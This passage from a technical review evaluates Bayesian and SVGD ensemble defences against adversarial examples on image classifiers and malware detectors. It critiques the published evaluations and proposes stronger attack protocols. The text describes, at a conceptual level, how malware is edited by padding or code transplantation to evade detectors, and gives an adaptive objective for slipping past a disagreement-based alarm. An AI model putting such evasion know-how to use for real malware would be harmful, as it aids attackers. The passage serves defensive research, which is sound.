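IG-BNN training also uses this attack, with ten steps instead of the test's twenty. Training can therefore make the particles robust to perturbations along the averaged gradients, and the test then checks for weaknesses in much the same directions. The averaged-prediction attack would use different directions whenever the particles disagree.

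The size of the resulting error is hard to predict. The information-gain penalty pulls the particles' predictions on attacked images together, and if those predictions agree closely, the two attacks are nearly the same. The gap between them could be large if the particles are as diverse as Doan and colleagues intend, so their evidence for diversity is also a reason to doubt that their attack was strong enough.

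The Square attack, a black-box method that needs only the model's outputs, was used to check for gradient masking. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that raise the loss. If it had fooled the model on more images than PGD did, the gradients PGD follows would have been misleading. The table gives accuracy under each attack.

| Dataset | Attack | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.055 | 0.07 |
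|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD with averaged gradients | 75.5 | 50.2 | 26.8 | 16.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Square | 82.3 | 78.9 | 71.0 | 63.2 |
| STL-10 | PGD with averaged gradients | 60.0 | 48.2 | 34.9 | 27.3 |
| STL-10 | Square | 63.8 | 61.3 | 59.3 | 57.6 |

PGD does far more damage at the larger budgets than Square, which uses no gradients, so IG-BNN's gradients contain useful information. This rules out the kind of failure seen in Carbone and colleagues' experiments, where random noise beat PGD. FGSM's results also support this conclusion, since its single step fooled IG-BNN on fewer images than PGD did.

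The comparison can't detect a milder problem. Even if the best possible attack left only 30% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 0.035, PGD could still leave 50.2% and Square 78.9%. Square is too weak here to be a useful check on PGD. On STL-10 at 0.035, it lowers accuracy by only 3 points from the clean 64.3%. A similar drop for Adv-BNN would have left about 57% accuracy, well above the misleading 37.6%, so the original evaluation would have passed the comparison.

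Doan and colleagues also do not state how many queries Square was allowed, a number that strongly affects how often the attack succeeds. They report results for the two attacks separately. Some images classified correctly under PGD may be misclassified under Square, so the share classified correctly under both could be lower than 50.2%.

They also checked the attack by running PGD for up to 100 steps. Accuracy fell during the first 20 and then stayed roughly level, which they interpret as the attack reaching its full strength. This shows that 20 steps were enough for this attack, but the Adv-BNN case shows that the result can't be extended to a different objective. Their PGD also starts from the clean image every time, so a longer run is not a substitute for several random starts.

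Feng and colleagues recommend raising the perturbation budget until the model fails, because a sufficiently large perturbation should fool any classifier. IG-BNN's accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls to 16.9% at a budget of 0.07, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. On STL-10 it is still 27.3%, so that test stops at too small a budget to show whether the attack can make the model fail.

### What transfer between particles shows

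Doan and colleagues also attacked individual particles at a budget of 0.015 and tested the resulting images on the others. Each particle had 0% accuracy on the images made to attack it, while the other particles classified those images with high accuracy. They interpret this as evidence that the particles are diverse and have different weaknesses.

The 0% is surprisingly low because a single adversarially trained network keeps 58.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 46.7% on STL-10 at the same budget, which is less than half the budget used in training. At least two explanations are possible, and the paper does not specify which images the figure includes.

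One possibility is that the experiment included only successful attacks. Researchers often measure transfer by collecting images that fool one network and checking how many also fool another. The 0% would then be true by definition and would not measure how robust each particle is.

The other explanation is that every particle really is that fragile, and the set is robust because of averaging. This could be true because training uses one attack against the whole set, so no particle has to resist an attack aimed at it alone. In the ensemble with error-correcting output codes, training with this kind of shared attack produced a less robust set than training with separate attacks. Reporting each particle's accuracy on all test images, including those where the attack failed, would distinguish the two explanations.

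Under either explanation, low transfer does not show that the set is hard to fool. Suppose one network uses only the left half of an image and another uses only the right half. A perturbation built against the first has no effect on the second, so transfer is zero. But because the ℓ∞ budget applies to each pixel separately, an attacker can change both halves by the full amount and fool both networks at once. Averaging protects the set only if the networks need conflicting changes to the same pixels, or if no allowed perturbation fools enough of them together. A transfer test checks neither condition, because it optimises each perturbation against a single network.

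### Diverse ensembles that broke

Other ensemble defences have run into this problem. Feng and colleagues note that many published defences failed once someone implemented a known attack carefully or adapted it to the defence. They cite a 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues, who circumvented thirteen defences with such adaptive attacks. One of those defences was the original version of ADP, which trains an ensemble's members to spread probability differently over the wrong classes.

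TRS is a closer parallel to the transfer experiment, because it makes members' loss gradients dissimilar to reduce transfer between them. In Deng and Mu's comparison, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 9.10% under AutoAttack at 8/255. ADP did much better there, probably because of adversarial training, since diversity alone had not protected the original version.

Unlike the broken version of ADP, IG-BNN trains on multi-step attacks. Feng and colleagues regard adversarial training as the only kind of defence whose empirical robustness at standard budgets has held up over time. A better attack is therefore more likely to remove part of IG-BNN's lead, as happened with Adv-BNN, than to reduce its robust accuracy to near zero.

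### A test that would settle the matter

Feng and colleagues discuss IG-BNN in an appendix but did not attack it, so their re-tests did not check its scores. A decisive test would need to attack IG-BNN and a control in exactly the same way. The natural control is the missing ensemble of ten networks, each adversarially trained independently on its own attacks. SVGD without the penalty should also be tested, to separate the effect of SVGD from that of the penalty.

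Ten fixed particles are easier to test than a fitted Gaussian because they always give the same output for a given input. The attacker can therefore compute the exact gradient instead of estimating it by averaging over randomly sampled networks. Standard software such as AutoAttack can treat the whole set as one model.

The test would attack each image in several ways:

- PGD on the loss of the averaged prediction, with 100 steps and five random starts
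- PGD with averaged gradients, using the same number of steps and starts
- PGD on the margin between the correct class and the strongest wrong class in the averaged prediction
- AutoAttack, which includes Square, with log p̄ as its logits
- Transfer attacks built against the other two sets of networks

An image should count as robust only if the set classifies it correctly after every attack. The budgets should include 8/255, for comparison with the public leaderboard, and 0.035, for comparison with the published scores. They should increase until accuracy reaches zero. If accuracy levels off above zero, the attack is failing and the scores at smaller budgets are unreliable too. The testers should also record how many gradients are exactly zero, and put the networks' normalisation layers in test mode so that the other images in a batch can't affect a prediction.

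This would take little compute compared with training. Each of the PGD attacks needs 10 × 100 × 5 = 5,000 network gradients per image, or 5 million for 1,000 test images. IG-BNN computes the same number in one pass through the CIFAR-10 training set. With 1,000 images, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 1.6 points, small enough to check a lead of 10 points or more. Checking a 5-point difference, like the one between SVGD and the fitted Gaussian on STL-10, would require the full test set and several training runs of each method.

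## Evasion attacks on malware detectors

An attacker has less control over the input to a malware detector than over an image, where every pixel can be set directly. The detector usually converts a program into a list of numbers first, and the attacker can change those numbers only by changing the program, which must still run and do its damage. Doan, Yang and colleagues designed Adv-MalBayes for this setting. It uses the same SVGD update and averaged-gradient attack as IG-BNN, without the information-gain penalty. They argue that training on altered numbers also protects against altered programs.

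### Programs and feature vectors

Researchers call the set of all programs the problem space and the set of all possible lists of numbers the feature space. A feature mapping Φ turns a program z into a feature vector x = Φ(z). Adv-MalBayes works on Windows programs and uses the mapping from EMBER, a public malware dataset. Its 2,381 features describe such things as the file's header, text strings and imported functions.

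A gradient attack on the network identifies which features to raise or lower, but not which bytes to edit. The feature map Φ has no derivative, because a program is a sequence of discrete bytes. It also has no inverse, because many programs can share one vector and many vectors match no working program. Features also depend on one another. For instance, adding an imported function can change the file's size and strings. *PAD* (Li, Cui et al., 2023) calls features that change in this way side-effect features.

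Attackers rely on edits that should not change the program's behaviour. They can append bytes to the end of a file, or write into regions that Windows never loads into memory. For Android apps, *REPLICANT* (2026) describes transplantation as the most established method. The attacker copies self-contained pieces of code from harmless apps into the malware, using pieces whose effects on the detector's features are known.

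Adversarial training would require new edits of this kind to every malware sample in every batch, which is impractical for SOREL-20M, a dataset from the security company Sophos with about 12.7 million training samples. Adv-MalBayes instead runs PGD on the feature vectors, taking 20 steps of size 0.02 and keeping each feature within 0.03 of its original value.

### The subset argument

A short lemma supports this shortcut. Let Ω be the constraints an edited program must satisfy, such as still working, and let Υ be the limits on changes to the feature vector. If an edited program z′ satisfies Ω and evades the detector, then its vector Φ(z′) also evades the detector, because the detector's output depends only on the vector. If Φ(z′) also lies within Υ, it is a feature-space adversarial example. Real adversarial malware then corresponds to a subset of the feature-space adversarial examples, so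 a detector that resists all of these examples must also resist the real malware.

This reasoning is valid, but its conclusion depends on Φ(z′) lying within Υ. Doan assumes this in the thesis's proof, stating that Ω is at least as strict as Υ. But in training, Υ is a box that extends 0.03 either way from the original vector, and the rules in Ω don't include that limit. They require the program to keep working, which it can do after a very large edit.

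One attack tested in the paper adds 100,000 copies of a single byte value to a file. The EMBER vector includes the share of the file's bytes that take each of the 256 possible values. In a 100,000-byte file with evenly spread values, the attack raises the share for the added value from about 0.004 to 0.50, an increase roughly 17 times the training budget of 0.03. Taking logarithms of the features first, as log(1 + v), would only reduce the change to about 0.40. The original file would have to be larger than about 3.2 megabytes for the change to stay within the budget.

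The detector must also resist every vector in the box, and Adv-MalBayes does not. On SOREL-20M, its score falls from 95.5% without an attack to 94.2% under PGD at the training budget, so PGD finds evasive vectors inside the box for at least 1% of the samples. Some of these vectors may match no real program, but the lemma still gives no guarantee for those samples.

Li and colleagues make the premise of the subset argument more plausible by using a larger box. Each feature can take any value that file edits could give it, with no limit on the total change. They also ignore the dependencies between features, since this only gives the training attack more freedom. They acknowledge that training against more perturbations may reduce accuracy on ordinary files.

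The box cannot grow without limit, because it may come to include the vectors of harmless programs. *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* (2017) separates two causes of failure under attack:

increase in error = (E_att(f′) − E(f*)) + (E_att(f*) − E_att(f′))

Here f* is the best classifier before the attack, f′ is the best one after it, E is the error on ordinary data and E_att is the error on attacked data. Retraining on attacked samples can remove the second part. The first part remains because edited malware now shares feature vectors with harmless files, and no classifier can tell apart files with the same vector. Like any other training method, SVGD can reduce only the second part, so a defence against the first needs better features.

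### Results on attacked feature vectors

Doan, Yang and colleagues use a small network with layers of 512, 512 and 128 units and about 1.5 million weights. They train five particles on SOREL-20M and 20 on EMBER, which has 600,000 training samples. The table gives the percentage of malware samples that each detector classifies correctly under PGD. It also includes SOREL-20M results from Doan's thesis for Adv-BNN and for ten particles.

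| Dataset | Detector | No attack | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOREL-20M | One adversarially trained network | 95.4 | 93.3 | 89.9 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 13.3 |
| SOREL-20M | Adv-BNN | 94.6 | 93.0 | 89.3 | 56.7 | 17.4 | 15.0 |
| SOREL-20M | Adv-MalBayes, 5 particles | 95.5 | 94.2 | 90.5 | 62.9 | 25.4 | 23.1 |
| SOREL-20M | Adv-MalBayes, 10 particles | 96.3 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 70.0 | 35.2 | 30.8 |
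| EMBER | One adversarially trained network | 86.9 | 82.4 | 79.5 | 64.0 | 51.3 | 42.8 |
| EMBER | Adv-MalBayes, 20 particles | 89.2 | 86.7 | 84.8 | 78.0 | 63.1 | 52.6 |

At an attack budget of 0.1, the SVGD detector leads the single network by 15.1 points on SOREL-20M and 14.0 on EMBER. At the training budget of 0.03, it leads by only 0.9 and 4.3 points. The SVGD detector therefore helps most against attacks stronger than those used in training, which may be useful because the padding example suggests that real edits often exceed the training budget.

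On SOREL-20M at an attack budget of 0.1, Adv-BNN's fitted Gaussian accounts for 9.0 points of the 15.1-point gain, and SVGD adds 6.2. At 0.2 and 0.3, the Gaussian does little better than the single network, while SVGD is about 8 points ahead. Going from five particles to ten adds another 7 to 10 points at budgets of 0.1 and above. Doan takes this as a sign that more particles capture the posterior better, but averaging more independently trained networks could have the same effect. As with IG-BNN, the published comparisons do not include an adversarially trained deep ensemble of the same size.

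The repulsion settings also make it hard to credit the posterior. On SOREL-20M, γ/n is 0.01/5 = 0.002. Assuming again that the loss is averaged, the calculation used for the image defence gives a repulsion about 25,000 times too strong, so the 12.7 million samples carry only as much weight as 500 should.

The averaged-gradient attack may also make the larger models look more robust than they are, because it is biased towards networks it has already fooled, which cannot happen with a single network. At a budget of 0.3, the ten-particle detector scores 92.2% under FGSM but only 30.8% under PGD. The FGSM scores mainly reflect how weak a single-step attack is, although Doan, Yang and colleagues present them as evidence that robustness transfers to other attacks.

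### Real adversarial malware

The more relevant test uses programs that still run. The first set contains 7,137 real malware files, each with the 100,000 added bytes described above. The second contains 1,001 files that Erdemir and colleagues released in 2021, made with a stronger method called the Greedy Attack. The additional baselines are LightGBM, a detector built from decision trees, and MalConv, a network that reads raw bytes. The table shows the percentage of files detected in each set.

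| Detector | Padded files | Greedy Attack files |
|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 29.2 | – |
| LightGBM | 92.5 | 11.2 |
| One network, ordinary training | 69.5 | 74.9 |
| Bayesian network, ordinary training | 72.5 | 83.1 |
| One network, adversarial training | 92.6 | 91.8 |
| Adv-MalBayes | 99.9 | 99.9 |

Adv-MalBayes misses about seven files in the first set and one in the second, compared with about 530 and 80 for the single adversarially trained network. Most of the improvement over an ordinary network comes from adversarial training, which adds 23 points on the first set and 17 on the second. Using several networks instead of one then adds another 7 and 8 points.

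But nobody built these files to evade Adv-MalBayes. The padding is the same for every file, whatever the detector, and Erdemir and colleagues released their files before Adv-MalBayes existed. Neither set tests the paper's threat model, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the detector. Even the undefended network detects about 70% to 75% of the files.

Both sets also contain only malware, so a program that labelled every file as malicious would score 100%. To interpret the 99.9%, we need the false-positive rate, the share of harmless files that the detector flags at the same threshold. Doan, Yang and colleagues don't report it for these tests. They plot detection against false positives on SOREL-20M, but don't mark the threshold used for the 99.9%. The thesis gives detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate for networks without adversarial training. The Bayesian version detects 97.95%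 of malware on SOREL-20M and 86.43% on EMBER, compared with 97.74% and 84.32% for the non-Bayesian version.

The missing rate matters because Adv-MalBayes detects more of the edited malware than of the unedited malware in its own test data, where it scores 95.5% on SOREL-20M and 89.2% on EMBER. The edited files may come from families that are easy to recognise, the edits may look suspicious, or the detector may tend to flag any unfamiliar file. In the last case, it would also flag unusual but harmless software. Running the detector on harmless files with the same padding would help distinguish these explanations.

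### Detecting attacks from disagreement

In a later paper, *Bayesian Learned Models Can Detect Adversarial Malware For Free* (2024), Doan, Nguyen and colleagues drop adversarial training and use disagreement between networks to detect attacks. They argue that edited malware tends to fall in parts of the feature space with little training data, where networks that agree elsewhere should disagree. They train ten networks on ordinary files and measure disagreement with the quantity that IG-BNN calls information gain, treating a high value as a sign of a possible attack.

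Unlike the earlier studies, this one includes a deep ensemble of ten networks as a control. The other controls are a fitted Gaussian and dropout, which randomly switches off units to create variants of one network. The main dataset contains about 152,000 Android apps, each described by features that are either present or absent. For the problem-space test, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues collected more than 4,600 real malicious apps that a single base network had detected, and edited them with a transplantation attack.

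The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial sample gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen harmless file. Guessing gives 50%. At each step, the bit coordinate attack adds the feature with the largest gradient.

| Attack and budget | Dropout | Fitted Gaussian | Deep ensemble | SVGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android, transplanted code, 30 | 67.9 | 76.6 | 93.8 | 98.5 |
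| Android, transplanted code, 90 | 63.1 | 74.7 | 89.2 | 97.3 |
| Android, PGD on features, 30 | 17.7 | 18.6 | 74.5 | 97.6 |
| Android, PGD on features, 90 | 15.9 | 16.8 | 54.3 | 97.9 |
| Android, bit coordinate, 10 | 91.1 | 96.1 | 98.9 | 99.1 |
| PDF, gradient attack, 7 | 60.5 | 75.1 | 73.7 | 82.1 |
| PDF, gradient attack, 8 | 67.5 | 76.0 | 76.2 | 92.6 |

SVGD has the highest AUC in every row. Its lead over the deep ensemble ranges from 0.2 points under the bit coordinate attack to more than 40 under the larger PGD attack. Doan, Nguyen and colleagues also measured how far each network's predictions on the edited apps were from the group average, and SVGD's networks differed the most. This is better evidence for the repulsive term than any image result, because the ensemble has the same number of networks. The greater disagreement also contrasts with D'Angelo and Fortuin's result on ordinary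 images, where SVGD's networks disagreed no more than an ensemble's. The tables don't show variation between training runs, but a gap of 40 points is unlikely to be noise.

Dropout and the fitted Gaussian score far below 50% under PGD. Their variants' predictions differ less on the attacked malware than on harmless files, so an alarm based on disagreement would mostly flag harmless files. The attack apparently pushes the malware well into the region that these models confidently label harmless.

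The same could happen to SVGD if the attacker aimed for it. The attacks in the study are designed only to get malware classified as harmless, not also to lower the disagreement score. The paper doesn't make clear whether PGD was run against each set of networks separately or only against the single base network. If it was run only against the base network, SVGD's 97.9% would mainly show that the other networks don't share that network's weaknesses.

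Li and colleagues distinguish between oblivious attacks, which ignore an added alarm, and adaptive attacks, which try to evade it as well. An adaptive attack on the SVGD detector could maximise

L(x′) − λ · IG(x′)

where L is the loss of the average prediction on the true label, "malware", and λ sets how much the attacker cares about the alarm. Both terms have gradients, so PGD on the features could optimise this directly. If the attack made all ten networks confident that the file was harmless, it would avoid both detection and disagreement. Feng and colleagues' attacks on image classifiers, which lowered uncertainty after causing a mistake, suggest that this is a serious threat.

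Doan's thesis had suggested that such an attacker would either attack too weakly to fool the detector or strongly enough for the detector's uncertainty to reveal the attack. For an adversarially trained SVGD detector, the spread of uncertainty was visibly different between ordinary malware and malware attacked at a budget of 0.1. Testing this argument also requires an adaptive attack. In 2024, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues were more cautious and said they did not claim that uncertainty alone is a strong defence.

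They describe the detection as free because it requires no adversarial training and, they say, doesn't reduce ordinary performance. But on ordinary Android apps, the SVGD detector finds 91.7% of malware, compared with 93.1% for a single network and 93.5% for the ensemble. Its AUC for ordinary detection is also slightly lower, at 95.5% against 96.4% and 96.9%. People must spend time investigating alarms, too. Disagreement was also higher on 1,000 malicious apps from 2022 and 2023 than on the older data. This could help show when a detector needs retraining, but a high score may therefore indicate new software rather than an attack.

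### Defences without a distribution over weights

Li and colleagues' defence, PAD, adversarially trains one network to recognise malware and a second, ψ, to recognise inputs outside the normal data. If the second network flags a file that the first classifies as harmless, PAD returns "not sure". The training attack targets both networks by maximising the first network's loss minus λψ(x′), so PAD trains against the kind of adaptive attack that the SVGD study left out. This attack perturbs only malware, since an attacker gains nothing by making harmless files look malicious. The Adv-MalBayes algorithm, as printed, perturbs both malware and harmless files.

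The design of ψ supports a partial guarantee. Its output is a strongly convex function of the input, so it curves upwards in every direction. If the malware network is smooth and λ is large enough, subtracting λψ leaves the attacker's objective with a single peak. Gradient steps can find that peak, so training uses something close to the worst attack of that type. With a small λ, the objective can have many peaks, as in ordinary adversarial training, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who gives less weight to avoiding the alarm.

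PAD's training attack also combines three versions of PGD, each with a different distance measure, and keeps the most damaging result at each step. Li and colleagues tested the defence on two Android datasets, with 13 oblivious and 18 adaptive attacks. It kept at least 81.18% accuracy under 30 attacks on one dataset and 83.45% under 27 on the other. Without an attack, it reduced accuracy by less than 2.16 points. The main exception was a mimicry attack, which edits malware to resemble several harmless apps in turn and keeps whichever version evades detection. Weak features limit any classifier in this situation. The scores aren't comparable with those of Adv-MalBayes, which come from Windows files and different attacks, but PAD's tests cover a much wider range of attackers.

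*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) removes the need to search for attacks during training. It argues that small perturbations are a poor model of malware evasion, because an attacker can bloat a file with useless sections or system calls. The paper proposes monotonic detectors, whose malware score never falls when a feature increases, so an attacker cannot lower the score by adding material. A simple example is a weighted sum of the features with no negative weights. The paper also proves a converse, that any robust detector can be split into a mapping to hidden features followed by a monotonic detector. It concludes that researchers should address the problem in the feature mapping, which Adv-MalBayes leaves unchanged.

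Li and colleagues note that monotonic classifiers can resist attacks that add features or attacks that remove them, but not both, and that they tend to lose notable accuracy. However, the monotonic guarantee covers additions of any size, whereas Adv-MalBayes trains only on changes of up to 0.03.

Other defences make the attacker's search harder. *EGAMA-RC* (2026) describes MalProtect, which looks for signs of an attack in the queries a detector receives, and StratDef, which varies the models it uses to make the attacker less certain of the target. Query monitoring can help against an attacker who has to probe the detector from outside, but it offers little against the white-box attacker in Adv-MalBayes's threat model, who can prepare the file on a private copy of the detector.

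The form of the attack used in adversarial training matters. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tested detectors that update as malware changes, using PGD on features and MalGuise, an attack that edits the program file itself. Adversarial training on the original data was essential for the defences against PGD, but it only marginally improved those against MalGuise and severely reduced their detection of ordinary malware. The paper concludes that adversarial training designed for attacks on images does not carry over to malware. A detector with no defence also resisted MalGuise surprisingly well, so a high score on edited programs may not be due to adversarial training.

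## Computing cost and cheaper versions

Adversarial training already makes one network expensive to train, and SVGD multiplies that expense by the number of particles. A convenient unit of cost is the pass, in which one network processes a minibatch of images forwards and then works backwards to find the gradients. A ten-step attack on ten particles takes 100 passes, and updating the weights takes another 10. (These counts and the other cost estimates below are original to this reference.)

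| Training method | Attack passes | Update passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, plain training | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One network, adversarial training | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Ten networks, each attacked separately | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| Ten SVGD particles, shared attack | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| IG-BNN, with its penalty | 100 | 20 | 120 |

IG-BNN needs ten extra passes because its information-gain penalty also uses gradients from the clean images. Adv-MalBayes uses 20 attack steps, so it needs 105 passes with five particles and 420 with twenty. Shortening the attack would reduce the number of passes the most. If one-step attacks from a random start work as well for a set of particles as Wong and colleagues found for single networks, ten particles would need only 20 passes.

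SVGD's own calculations add almost nothing to the total computation. Ten particles require 45 pairwise distances, each computed over about 15 million weights. Computing these distances and mixing the gradients takes roughly 10 billion arithmetic operations, while the 110 passes on a batch of 128 images take more than 15 trillion. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of particles, but even with 100 particles, SVGD's own calculations would make up only around 1% of the operations or less.

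Memory is a bigger problem. Ten VGG-16 networks need about 0.6 GB for their weights, and about three times that when training stores a gradient and a momentum value for each weight. Ten copies of the largest network in Bartoldson and colleagues' study would need about 38 GB. SVGD has to keep all the particles available at once because every update mixes their gradients, whereas a deep ensemble can train its networks one after another or on separate machines.

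Each prediction also takes ten forward passes instead of one. For a classifier in heavy use, this can eventually cost more than the training.

### What else the budget could buy

With the compute needed to train ten particles, a defender could instead adversarially train one network that does ten times as much computation per image, or train the original network on ten times as many images. Training on more images would not slow predictions.

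Larger networks and more training data account for most of the 30-point rise on the public leaderboard since Mądry and colleagues' original method. That gain is larger than any reported for SVGD, and it holds under a stronger attack. But the leading network trained on 300 million synthetic images and used far more than ten times the usual amount of computation.

Hamidi and Ye (2024), in *Adversarial Training via Adaptive Knowledge Amalgamation of an Ensemble of Teachers*, assume that larger adversarially trained networks are generally more robust, but their results support this only in part. In one experiment, they trained networks together on CIFAR-10 in groups of three, all the same size, and tested each network alone at a budget of 8/255. The best ResNet-18, with about 11 million weights, and the best WideResNet-34-10, with about 46 million, both scored 60.0% under PGD. Under the Carlini–Wagner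 attack, which optimises a different objective, the ResNet-18 scored 53.1% and the WideResNet-34-10 scored 56.4%.

Neither comparison shows whether SVGD is a good use of computation. Finding out would require training a single network and a set of particles with the same number of operations and testing both under the same attacks, which Doan and colleagues did not do in their 2022 experiments.

### Bella: small changes to one frozen network

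Bella, the 2025 method of Doan, Shamsi and colleagues, reduces the memory needed for each particle. It freezes the weights θ₀ of one pretrained network and gives each particle a small change of its own. For a layer whose weights form a d₁ × d₂ matrix, particle i has

θᵢ = θ₀ + BᵢAᵢ

where Bᵢ is a d₁ × r matrix and Aᵢ is an r × d₂ matrix. The rank r is small, usually 4 in their experiments. The product has the same shape as the full matrix but needs only r(d₁ + d₂) numbers. In the CLIP model they used, a typical layer is 768 × 3,072, so a rank-4 change takes 15,360 numbers instead of about 2.4 million. Bella changes 24 such matrices. Five particles therefore train 1.84 million weights in total, compared with 567 million for five full copies.

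SVGD then runs on the small matrices, but its kernel measures the distance between the products BᵢAᵢ. This is sensible because different factors can give the same product. Doubling every number in B and halving every number in A, for instance, leaves the network unchanged. The distance is also cheap to compute without forming the products, because

⟨BᵢAᵢ, BⱼAⱼ⟩ = ⟨BᵢᵀBⱼ, AᵢAⱼᵀ⟩

and the matrices on the right are only r × r. For the CLIP layer above, this cuts the work by a factor of about 150.

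The signs in Bella's printed update must be a misprint, because they would lower the probability of the correct label and pull the particles together. The update also multiplies each kernel value by the particle's own gradient, whereas ordinary SVGD uses the other particle's gradient, so it is unclear whether Bella's particles share gradients.

The memory savings are large:

| CLIP models | Particles | Memory in training | Storage |
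|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 | 5.05 GB | 433 MB |
| Full SVGD | 5 | 8.35 GB | 2,222 MB |
| Full SVGD | 40 | 48.45 GB | 17,735 MB |
| Bella | 5 | 4.50 GB | 439 MB |
| Bella | 100 | 5.19 GB | 572 MB |

Each additional full particle takes about 1.15 GB of memory, compared with about 7 MB for each additional Bella particle. The 48 GB processor used in the experiments can hold at most 40 full particles.

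Bella saves much less computing time than memory. *Soft Specialists* (2026), which trains low-rank ensembles of language models, describes how to evaluate all the particles in parallel on one copy of the frozen weights. But the particles' intermediate results differ from the first changed layer onwards, so the later layers must still process the batch once for each particle. Training 100 Bella particles with a ten-step attack would take 1,100 passes per minibatch. Doan, Shamsi and colleagues compare memory and storage, but not running time.

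On clean images, Bella performs nearly as well as full SVGD. Every method below except the single network uses five particles. The Bella ensemble trains its small changes independently, without SVGD.

| Dataset | One network | Bella ensemble | Bella with SVGD | Full SVGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.86% | 97.32% | 97.57% | 97.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.14% | 86.02% | 87.63% | 87.03% |
| CAMELYON17 | 90.25% | 93.11% | 93.61% | 93.98% |
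| DomainNet | 69.75% | 80.34% | 81.41% | 83.66% |
| ImageNet | 76.87% | 77.29% | 78.24% | 79.36% |

Bella matches full SVGD on the two CIFAR datasets but falls behind by 1.1 points on ImageNet and 2.3 on DomainNet. SVGD adds 0.9 points on average to the low-rank ensemble, compared with 0.5 for the full networks. This is consistent with repulsion being more useful when little else makes the particles differ, although most of these gaps are within the margins of error.

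On CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise, Bella scores 67.9%, compared with 75.7% for full SVGD and 72.9% for a full deep ensemble. On blurred images, it scores slightly higher than both.

The paper also applies Bella to LLaVA, a model with 7 billion weights that answers questions about pictures. Doan, Shamsi and colleagues could not modify the gradients in their training software, as SVGD requires, so they fine-tuned several models with different random seeds and learning rates instead. The result labelled "SVGD" averages two models with very different weights, and the one labelled "ensemble" averages two similar models. The dissimilar pair was more accurate on yes/no questions (92.5% against 91.2%), which is evidence that diversity helps but does not show that SVGD works at that size.

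### Bella under attack

The paper makes conflicting claims about Bella's adversarial robustness. Its introduction says that Bella performs comparably to full SVGD and ensembles "with the exception of adversarial robustness". A few lines later, the list of contributions claims robustness on par with theirs. This could mean robustness to unfamiliar data rather than to attacks, but the caption of the figure on attacks also calls Bella's performance comparable.

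The evidence is too weak to settle the matter. The only attack is one-step FGSM on CIFAR-10, and the paper describes no adversarial training for any of the models. A plot shows full SVGD and the full ensemble slightly ahead of Bella, and all of them ahead of a single network. The appendix lists exact scores only for Bella, with five particles of rank 16 and different values of the repulsion weight γ:

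| γ | Budget 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 53.7% | 50.4% | 48.1% | 40.9% |
| 0.05 | 56.1% | 53.7% | 51.2% | 42.5% |
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 50.6% | 47.3% | 40.7% |
| 0.3 | 54.2% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 42.5% |

These networks are fragile. At a budget of 0.001, about a quarter of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store, accuracy is already far below the 97.6% that Bella reaches on clean images with rank 4. Raising the budget thirtyfold lowers accuracy by only about another 13 points, which suggests that FGSM is a poor attack at the larger budgets. Under PGD at a budget near 0.03, Bella's accuracy would probably fall to about 5%, as it did for Feng and colleagues' networks without adversarial training.

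Increasing γ from 0.01 to 0.05 raises accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points. Doan, Shamsi and colleagues attribute this to greater diversity. But most of the gain disappears at 0.2 and some of it returns at 0.3, so the gain may just be variation between training runs. There is also no run with γ set to 0.

They attribute the full models' slight advantage to greater diversity, since those models can adjust every weight. In their appendix, though, Bella's particles disagree with their average prediction on clean CIFAR-10 images at least as much as the full particles do. But disagreement on clean images does not show whether one perturbation can fool all the particles.

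When particles share frozen weights and differ only by rank-4 changes, an attack can probably exploit the weights they share. A rank-4 change affects a layer's output only through four directions of its input. If that input has 768 dimensions, a random disturbance has on average only about 0.5% of its squared length in those directions, and the particles respond to the rest through the same frozen weights. An attack's direction is not random, but it can be chosen to exploit this shared response.

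In the linear model from the opening section, suppose each particle's weights are w₀ + δᵢ, where the absolute values of the entries in δᵢ add up to a tenth of the same sum for w₀. A perturbation built against w₀ alone then has at least 90% as much effect on every particle as on a model with weights w₀, however many particles there are. The attacker may not need access to the particles, because anyone can download CLIP's pretrained weights and use them to prepare a transfer attack.

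One improvement would be to start from an adversarially trained network and train the small changes on attacked images. The shared part would then be robust itself. This would keep the memory savings but require the full number of attack passes. The Bella paper does not test this approach.

### Low-rank networks trained from scratch

Toure and Stephens (2026) write each weight matrix as a product ABᵀ and fit independent Gaussians to the entries of A and B. Their method does not use SVGD or require a pretrained network. Weights in the same row or column share entries of A or B, so their uncertainties are correlated. Adv-BNN cannot represent these correlations because it gives each weight a separate Gaussian.

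One experiment trained a small transformer to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The low-rank model had 1.5 million trained parameters and took 8.2 minutes to train, compared with 49.6 million and 64.7 minutes for an ensemble of five. Its accuracy was 80.6%, compared with 82.5% for the ensemble and 75.2% for a full-rank Gaussian. On smaller networks, the low-rank method saved memory but hardly any time.

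The main experiments measure accuracy, calibration and the detection of unfamiliar data, but not robustness to attacks. After training on adult intensive-care records, the low-rank model was better than the ensemble at recognising newborns' records as different, with an AUC of 0.80 against 0.74, but this result does not show how it would handle records altered to deceive it.

### One network at prediction time

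Low-rank methods still evaluate several networks for each prediction. Averaging the particles' weights into a single network, called a model soup, can avoid this. Doan, Shamsi and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell from 87.3% to 86.7% for full SVGD and from 88.1% to 83.6% for Bella. The small drop for full SVGD suggests that its particles were in one connected region of good weights, not in separate modes. They did not test the soups under attack.

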